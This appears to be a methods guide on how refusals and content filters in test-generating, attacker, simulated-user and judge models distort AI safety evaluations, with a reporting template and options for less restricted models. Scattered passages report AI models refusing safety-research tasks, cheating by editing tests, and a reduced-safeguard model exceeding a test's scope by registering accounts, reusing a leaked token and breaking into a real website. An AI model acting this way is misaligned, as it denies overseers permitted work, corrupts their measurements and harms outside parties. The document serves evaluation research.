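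A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, for example by giving a harmful transcript a 4 every time. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times, the Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied a good deal.

The set needs both mild and severe transcripts, and it needs to cover every category in the test, not just the most alarming ones. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those were requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. By human labels, attacks succeeded about equally often against Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). Llama 3 looked safer when measured with the classifier (4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3), but Llama 2 looked safer when measured with OpenAI's moderation tool (3.5% and 7.7%).

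The choice of transcripts matters too. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts to choose a judge to detect evaluation awareness, meaning that a target says it is being tested. At least one candidate judge had already flagged each of the 65, so the set could not reveal cases that every judge missed. Adding a random sample of unflagged transcripts would fill that gap.

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend calculating the score that a method with no understanding would get. If 90% of the transcripts are harmless, a judge that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time. The evaluator should therefore report the judge's accuracy and refusals separately for harmful and harmless transcripts. If the judge scores 20 severe transcripts without refusing any, its true refusal rate on such material could still be as high as 14%.

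### 5. Swap one instrument model at a time

An evaluator can check whether a result depends on one instrument model by replacing only that model and seeing whether the result changes. Gupta and colleagues ran this check on two of Bloom's stages.

For the ideation stage, the researchers compared political questions from four generators. GPT-5's were almost all neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more that leaned towards the Democrats and Kimi K2 wrote more that leaned conservative. GPT-5's neutrality need not come from its safety training. Claude Opus 4.1's questions also became largely neutral, with no change to its safety training, when the researchers gave it web search and pointed it to the two parties' websites.

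During rollout, four models ran the same scenarios for three of the odd traits. For one trait, growing more cheerful, the prompted and ordinary targets' scores differed by about 6 points on the 10-point scale with most rollout models, but by only 1 point with GPT-5. A safety filter is unlikely to explain this, since cheerfulness is harmless.

These swaps show that Bloom's results depend on the instrument model, but not that filters caused the differences. Models from different developers also differ in skill, style and training data, any of which could change a score.

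Ahlqvist and colleagues traced a problem to one role by swapping models. To make Petri audits more realistic, they had a second model criticise the auditor's messages before they were sent. The auditor then rewrote each message, and a third model chose the most realistic version. The critic and the chooser were both copies of the target. When the target was GPT-5.5, the conversations strayed much further from their seeds than with other targets. The researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, on ten seeds, and only replacing the critic brought the conversations back.

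An instrument model that rarely refuses can soften a test more than one that refuses often. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to criticise high-stakes messages more often than GPT-5.5 did, which helped keep the tests on plan because the auditor got less advice that could lead it away from the seed. GPT-5.5 mentioned the seed's goal in only 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The effect of the simulated user on scores also varies between benchmarks. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulated user. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another test of agents that use tools, found much less variation, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across simulators.

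An agent's score can stay the same after one evaluation model is swapped for another, even if the two models differ in quality. On *UserProxyBench*'s telecom tasks, the agent earned the same reward, 0.947, with two simulated users whose own quality scores were 0.474 and 0.737. The most common fault among the simulators, giving away information too early, hardly changed the agent's pass rate on average.

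To show that a filter is the cause, an evaluator needs to make a narrower swap. For a content filter, they can run the same model on the same inputs with the filter on and off. For trained refusals, they need two models that differ only in safety training. OpenAI built a similar pair for its research on safe completions. Those models had the same architecture, pre-training data and amount of safety training, but the kind of safety training differed, so comparing them can't show the effect of having none. Most outside evaluators could not build such a pair.

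### 6. Compare with people and real conversations

All the instrument models in a swap may share a fault, so the evaluator also needs a comparison that does not come from a model. The simplest is a set of human-written prompts with the same categories and severity levels as the generated ones. If the target fails more often on the human-written set, the generator may have softened its prompts. The human writers may also have chosen harder topics, so someone should read both sets before concluding that the generator softened its prompts.

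Real conversations can replace both the test generator and the simulated user. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut off ChatGPT conversations after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to predict how often the model would misbehave after release, then checked the prediction against real use. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

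The method's predictions can still be far off. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, so a gap between test results and real behaviour may not be caused by a filter.

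Outside evaluators can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, though Williams and colleagues found that it gave weaker predictions. Ordinary traffic also contains few severe conversations, where filters matter most. Because the same GPT-5 grader labelled the replies before and after release, any bias it had would affect both figures and might not show up as a prediction error, so only human labels would reveal it.

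For simulated users, *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) separates two questions: whether the final score matches the score from real conversations, and whether the simulated conversations resemble real ones. A simulated customer who is too polite but confusing could produce the right score by accident, because the politeness makes the test easier and the confusion makes it harder.

The checks also need testing. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four sets of simulator metrics it tested detected the bias. An evaluator can run a similar test by replacing 20 severe prompts with mild ones and seeing whether the checks detect the change.

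### Why realism is a different property

Evaluators who use Petri often measure how realistic a test looks, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) give a judge one test transcript and one real transcript and ask which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test. At 50%, the judge does no better than chance.

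They tried this on five coding scenarios that tempt the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to cheat by changing the tests its code has to pass. The average realism win rate was 4.6% with the standard auditor and 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The target's cheating rate did not change significantly. The reference sets had only 25 to 30 real transcripts each. A similar method did not help much with tests of sycophancy in ordinary chat.

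A test can have a high realism win rate and still be distorted by filters, because a softened message can be realistic. A test can also seem unrealistic for reasons unrelated to filters, as when a simulated customer swears convincingly but the shop's order system is obviously fake.

Filtering out harmful material would probably raise a pipeline's realism score if Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the judge. When Kissane and colleagues had it compare real transcripts with each other, it rated harmful conversations as the least realistic.

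Attempts to make tests more realistic can also change what they test. Anthropic found that its realism edits to Petri often moved the opportunity to misbehave later and surrounded it with routine material, and some targets missed it. Ahlqvist and colleagues raised the realism win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 10% to 26%, but the simulated users showed less harmful intent and put less pressure on the target. Without a reminder of what each test was for, the critic tended to steer the auditor towards bland conversation.

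A less direct test can be harder for the target to pass. In one scenario, the target is a shopping assistant on an illegal drug market. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused when the customer bluntly asked for a drug, but returned a ranked list of sellers when the customer wrote like an ordinary shopper. Across all scenarios, concerning behaviour in the less direct tests rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell for GPT-5.5. Evaluators should therefore measure realism and severity separately.

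### A reporting template

A report should let readers see where data went missing and which models were used. *REACT* (2026), a study of how to steer a model's reasoning, documents the judge in its main experiment well. It gives the exact version the researchers requested and confirms that every completed score came from that version. However, the researchers kept only the judge's scores and not its text, so nobody can check its reasons.

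The example below is for an invented test of whether a shop's support assistant insults difficult customers. Each stage's refusals are counted out of the items that reached that stage.

| | Mild | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios planned | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Test generator refused | 0 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 20 of 400 |
| Simulated user refused or blocked | 2 of 200 | 28 of 180 | 30 of 380 |
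| Judge refused | 1 of 198 | 13 of 152 | 14 of 350 |
| Conversations scored | 197 | 139 | 336 |
| Assistant insulted the customer | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| Rate among scored conversations | 3.0% | 25.9% | 12.5% |
| Worst-case range over planned scenarios | 3.0% to 4.5% | 18.0% to 48.5% | 10.5% to 26.5% |
| Customer milder than planned, in a sample read by a person | 1 of 50 | 15 of 50 | – |

| Role | Model requested | Model that answered | Content filter |
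|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Shop assistant, version 4.2 | Same for all calls | On, as in the product |
| Test generator | Model A, 1 October 2026 | Same for all calls | Provider's default |
| Simulated user | Model B, 12 September 2026 | Same for all calls | Provider's default |
| Judge | Model C, 1 October 2026 | Model C for 327 scores, fallback model D for 9 | Provider's default |

The overall rate of 12.5% doesn't show most of the uncertainty, because 61 of the 64 missing results come from severe scenarios. The worst-case range covers those missing results but not the softened ones. In the sample, 30% of the customers meant to be severe were milder than planned, so the true rate for severe customers could be higher than 48.5%.

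## Choosing between filtered, relaxed and unfiltered models

If the checks show that refusals or softening are distorting a result, the evaluator can replace the instrument model responsible with a less restricted one, though such a model may be hard to get and has other problems. The choice depends on the role, because a judge only has to read harmful text, while a test generator or an attacker has to write it.

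### Explaining the purpose to a standard model

The easiest option is to keep the standard model and tell it why the evaluator needs the material, as Bloom does with the text from its understanding stage. This needs no special access, and other researchers can rerun the evaluation with the same model. But nobody seems to have published how much an explanation lowers refusal rates, and most of the attacker models that Rahman and colleagues tried still refused when given one.

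Models sometimes refuse a task because of its research purpose. UK AISI gave Claude models AI safety research tasks to see whether they would sabotage the work. According to a summary by Nexairi, UK AISI confirmed no sabotage, but Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused the tasks. Their reasons included the direction of the research and its connection with their own training.

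An explanation may also make no difference to a content filter. Anthropic expects its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses because it chose a wide safety margin (*System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, 2026).

It can be enough to try another standard model, as AfriGuard's researchers did for both their generator and their judge.

### Switching off the content filters

A relaxed-filter endpoint helps only if the filter is blocking the work. In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Yoshioka (2025) reported that GPT-4.1 refused a prompt containing only the Japanese word for dorayaki, a pancake with a sweet filling, even though Yoshioka had turned off all the content filters. The model answered normally when part of the word was written in a different Japanese script.

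A forum moderator made an educated guess that the model itself had refused, separately from the filters that customers can configure. But the model's response had the status "incomplete", and trained refusals normally arrive as finished answers, so another check on the provider's side could have been responsible. Whatever the cause, turning off the available filters did not stop the refusals.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures that separate the two layers more clearly. It describes two levels of access for approved security professionals. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built by training GPT-5.6 Sol further on security tasks and making it less likely to refuse them. OpenAI measured how often each version completed requests for advanced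 security work, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without filters (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier security model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised the completion rate by half a percentage point, and the extra training raised it by another 93 points. If every request had the same chance of success, an attacker model with a 2% completion rate would need about 500 requests to deliver ten attacks, while one with a 95% rate would need 10 or 11.

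OpenAI created this test to measure the reduction in refusals, so it probably contains many requests that the standard model would refuse. On milder requests, the filters may be the main obstacle. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders because the filters can block legitimate work. An endpoint without the filter could also have completely changed Claude Fable 5.1's result in *EnigmaForge*.

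Anthropic offers two models that could help an evaluator measure the effect of a filter. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An evaluator with access to both could run the same inputs through each. Any consistent difference should come from the safeguards around the model, because the weights are the same. This comparison would not measure the effect of trained refusals or of filters on other subjects.

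### Microsoft's simulation service

With an evaluation service, the provider runs the less restricted model and the evaluator receives only its output. Microsoft's 2024 documentation, *Generate adversarial simulations for safety evaluation*, describes a service in which GPT-4 "with safety behaviors turned off" played an adversarial user. The evaluator connected the application to be tested and chose a format, such as question answering, conversation or search. The service returned transcripts for tests of hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. It could produce up to 1,384 question-and-answer exchanges and 1,018 conversations.

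In a later version, Microsoft uses a fine-tuned GPT-4o as the attacker and a second GPT-4o to label the results. Microsoft does not say whether the fine-tuning removed the attacker's refusals. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it may be a weak attacker against current targets.

The service lets ordinary customers run these tests without giving them an unrestricted model, but they have to use Microsoft's choice of tests and cannot add their own. It works best in English. Its tests for hateful content cover some groups defined by gender, race or nationality, but none defined by religion, disability or sexuality. An evaluator who wants prompts about hatred of Jews or Muslims as religious groups would need another tool, and models often refuse to write such prompts.

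Microsoft compared the automatic labels with human ones on a severity scale from 0 to 7, using 500 English texts for each type of content. It reports a high rate of approximate matches for sexual and self-harm content and a lower rate for violence and hate, but gives no figures. The guidelines for human and automatic labelling also differed somewhat.

The loosest of Microsoft's three measures counts two labels as a match if they are no more than two levels apart. Two labellers who picked from the eight levels at random would match 53% of the time. A judge that scored everything two levels too low would match every time, so this measure could miss a judge that safety training had made too lenient. The stricter measures, which allow a difference of one level or none, are more useful for detecting such a judge.

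### Helpful-only models as instruments

A helpful-only model deals with trained refusals directly. Anthropic describes its own as a version from the training process that has no safeguards.

When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.1, it used two investigator models, Claude Mythos 5 and a helpful-only variant of it. In each session, an investigator set up the situation, played the user and could invent the results of tools. The audit consisted of about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios, most of which people had written. Each investigator ran the conversation scenarios once. Claude Mythos 5 was also the judge.

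This is close to the experiment missing from research on simulated users and attackers, because two versions of one model, with and without safeguards, ran the same scenarios. However, Anthropic's charts average the scores over both investigators. If the target averaged 1 out of 10 for misbehaviour with the standard investigator and 3 with the helpful-only one, the chart would show 2. Separate averages would show how much the investigator's safeguards affect the result.

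Using a helpful-only investigator does not correct for leniency in the judge. If the judge, Claude Mythos 5, judged severe transcripts too leniently, it did so in both sets. Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in the audit, including unrealistic scenarios, very long conversations and languages other than English, but not refusals or softening by the investigator or the judge.

Training a model to refuse less can also change how well it works. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting software flaws. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber isn't a general helpful-only model, but its result is a reason for evaluators to check the quality of a replacement model's work as well as its refusal rate. A helpful-only model may still write like an assistant.

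### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, without a provider's filter or an account that the provider could suspend. The model stays the same until the evaluator changes it, so other researchers can repeat the work years later. Running an open-weight model is also the easiest way to meet PyRIT's requirement for an attacker endpoint without serious content moderation.

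Trained refusals remain, and Rahman and colleagues found that they vary a lot between models. An evaluator should therefore try several models on a sample of the planned requests, including the most severe ones, before choosing one. Versions edited to remove refusals need particular care because the editing can change other behaviour too.

A model that never refuses may still be a weak attacker, and can make a target look as safe as a strong attacker that often refuses would.

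### Base models as prompt writers

A base model has had no assistant training, so it is less likely to refuse a request or write in an assistant's polite style. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether base models could write better prompts for audits.

The researchers collected the first messages of real conversations from WildChat and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a short description of each. They gave base models many of these descriptions with their messages, either as examples in a prompt or as training data. The base models then wrote messages to match new descriptions, and Claude Opus 4.5 had to pick which of two messages was real. It mistook the base models' messages for real ones much more often than Claude Haiku 4.5's.

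Next, they gave one of the base models, Llama 3.1 405B, to a Petri auditor as a tool. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, described a message, chose one of several drafts and sent it to the target. The researchers ran ten audits for each of five sycophancy scenarios and had a judge compare them with real conversations in which the user was vulnerable or in a strange situation. The realism win rate for the first message alone rose from 23% to 47%, which is close to chance, but the rate for whole audits did not improve.

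The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the new tool, it cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases, down from 21%, but it still cited harmful subject matter and stories that developed too neatly. The judge also treated harmful subjects as suspicious in real conversations, so that objection partly reflects its own bias. It rarely cited neat stories in real conversations, so they are more likely to be a fault in the audits. The base model wrote only individual messages, while the auditor, an ordinary assistant model, still planned the conversation.

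The experiment did not measure refusals or severity, so it can't show whether base models prevent softening. It found that base models do not always write what the evaluator asked for. The trained base models followed descriptions better than the one that was only given examples, and all of them did worse on coding requests than on ordinary chat. A base model that misses part of a description may write a mild message where the plan called for a severe one, so someone has to compare its messages with the plan.

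### Who has had access, and on what terms

Outside testers have had access to models without refusals, mostly to test those same models. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the outside testers of early versions of GPT-5, who included UK AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Microsoft's AI Red Team. The highest level of access given to any of them included one version without filters and another that was either helpful-only or a base model. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks.

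In June 2026, OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one with fewer safeguards, and access to the model's unedited reasoning. METR (2026) reports that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

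The extra access did not give METR a reliable result either, because the result depended on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. Removing a model's safeguards does not solve this kind of problem. METR was estimating the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

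Anthropic also lets external evaluators test model versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has started to give a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with the evaluator Apollo Research. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with agreed limits on what they can see.

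Evaluators outside these arrangements can apply to a trusted-access programme. For Daybreak, OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires them to make legal statements about that use. Since September 2026, individual users have also needed a hardware security key. *Trusted access for cyber*, which covers an earlier OpenAI programme, states that the company's usage policies still apply to approved users. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. Applicants under *Trusted access for biology research* must also guarantee that their application is accurate.

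These programmes are designed for cybersecurity and life science work, so they offer little to someone who needs a model to generate hate speech or simulate a user in a mental health crisis. Even in cybersecurity, an evaluator would have to ask whether attacking another company's model counts as an approved use. Demand for such access goes well beyond evaluators. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals have faced high refusal rates from leading models.

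The developer of a helpful-only model decides who can use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes these models among the resources that evaluators may need, and it makes the same point about third-party evaluators' access in general. This control creates a conflict of interest if the developer's own model is the target, because the developer could refuse access after a result it disliked. Using another company's helpful-only model removes that conflict but may create a different one, because the evaluator would then depend on a competitor of the target's developer.

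Written agreements can reduce this dependence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that, before a review begins, developers and evaluators agree on access rights and a procedure for requesting more access if something unexpected turns up. It warns that too much developer control over access, notes or records could undermine an assessment's independence. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. An evaluator who borrows an instrument model should ask for the same right, so they can report which version they had and what they could not test.

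### Costs of fewer safeguards

Two incidents in July 2026 show what can happen when models with reduced safeguards have tools and internet access. OpenAI's account of them (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which UK AISI had disabled the model's cybersecurity classifiers to measure its underlying ability. UK AISI later identified 19 events in which models exceeded the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model registered accounts with outside services and reused an access token that another company's model had left in public. UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

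The second incident involved Irregular, a security testing company. Its environment was supposed to be offline, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and the model broke into the real website.

In both cases, the models were being tested rather than used to test other models, and missing filters were not the only cause. UK AISI points to unclear instructions about internet use, and Irregular points to its network configuration. But an attacker model that can run code has similar opportunities to cause harm, so it needs an isolated environment. A test generator that only returns text is much safer, unless the text is itself dangerous. OpenAI has said it will review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards, which could make such access harder to get.

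A log of successful attacks on a product can leak too, and it would help anyone who wants to attack that product. The developer may need time to fix the problem before the log becomes public, but keeping the log private makes it harder for others to check the results, as with ADVERSA's attack prompts.

A less restricted generator also exposes staff to more harmful text, because someone has to check whether it wrote what the plan required. Reading only a random sample limits this exposure but makes the results less precise. In the invented shop test, a person read 50 severe conversations and found that 15 customers were milder than planned. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 19% to 44%. Finding the same share in 200 conversations would narrow the interval to 24% to 37%, but someone would have to read 150 more. The evaluator should decide how much precision the result needs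 before assigning more reading.

Special access makes results harder to reproduce. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* lists an alias, `gpt-daybreak-blue-latest`, that currently points to GPT-5.6 Sol. Other researchers need separate approval to use it, and the alias may point to a different model by the time they get access. The evaluator should record the underlying model version and, if possible, repeat part of the test with an open-weight model.

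Finally, even ordinary models have produced simulated users who were more toxic than the people they represented, and a model with fewer restrictions, such as a helpful-only model, could exaggerate further. Its messages need to be compared with real ones, as a filtered model's do, because either model can misrepresent users.

### When a less restricted model is worth the cost

The opposing risk is a falsely reassuring score. If a developer releases a model because a softened test found few failures, users will encounter the failures that the test missed.

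Two of Anthropic's tests show how refusals can hide a risk. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused, so only the helpful-only version revealed the model's ability, which was well below the level needed. In September, the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive, partly because the campaign's audience was simulated. Still, tests of models that refuse the task would have missed the increase. These refusals came from the target, but refusals by an attacker or test generator can hide a risk in the same way.

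An evaluator can sometimes reach a decision with a filtered model. If a filtered pipeline finds serious failures and a person confirms them, the target has a problem, whatever else the pipeline missed. A less restricted model matters most when the filtered pipeline finds no serious failures, because the filters may have caused it to miss some.

The worst-case range helps to tell these situations apart. In the shop test, the assistant's rate of insulting severe customers was between 18.0% and 48.5%. If the shop would withdraw the assistant at any rate above 15%, it can decide now. If its limit is 25%, the missing conversations could change the decision, so it is worth finding a model that will complete them. A result just below the limit also deserves a second test because of softened messages.

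No study has compared all these options on the same evaluation, so the recommendations below are judgements based on separate pieces of evidence. A pilot run should come before adopting any of them.

| Role | Mild content, such as rudeness or flattery | Severe content, such as hate speech, fraud or suicidal thoughts | Content that is dangerous if it leaks, such as working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
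| Test generator | Standard model with the purpose explained | Open-weight model that accepts the topic, or a provider's service if it covers it; people write some severe cases | Experts write the cases, or a helpful-only or trusted-access model does so in a secure system |
| Attacker | Standard model, with refusals logged | Skilled open-weight model or helpful-only model, with a fixed number of delivered attacks | Helpful-only or trusted-access model in an isolated environment |
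| Simulated user | Standard model with examples of real messages; a relaxed filter is unlikely to help | Open-weight or helpful-only model, compared with real conversations where they exist | Standard model for ordinary messages; experts supply the dangerous details |
| Judge | Standard model, checked against human labels | Standard model that rarely refuses; relaxed-filter endpoint if a filter blocks it; people score what is still missing | Relaxed-filter or helpful-only model in a secure system; experts score a sample and everything it refuses |
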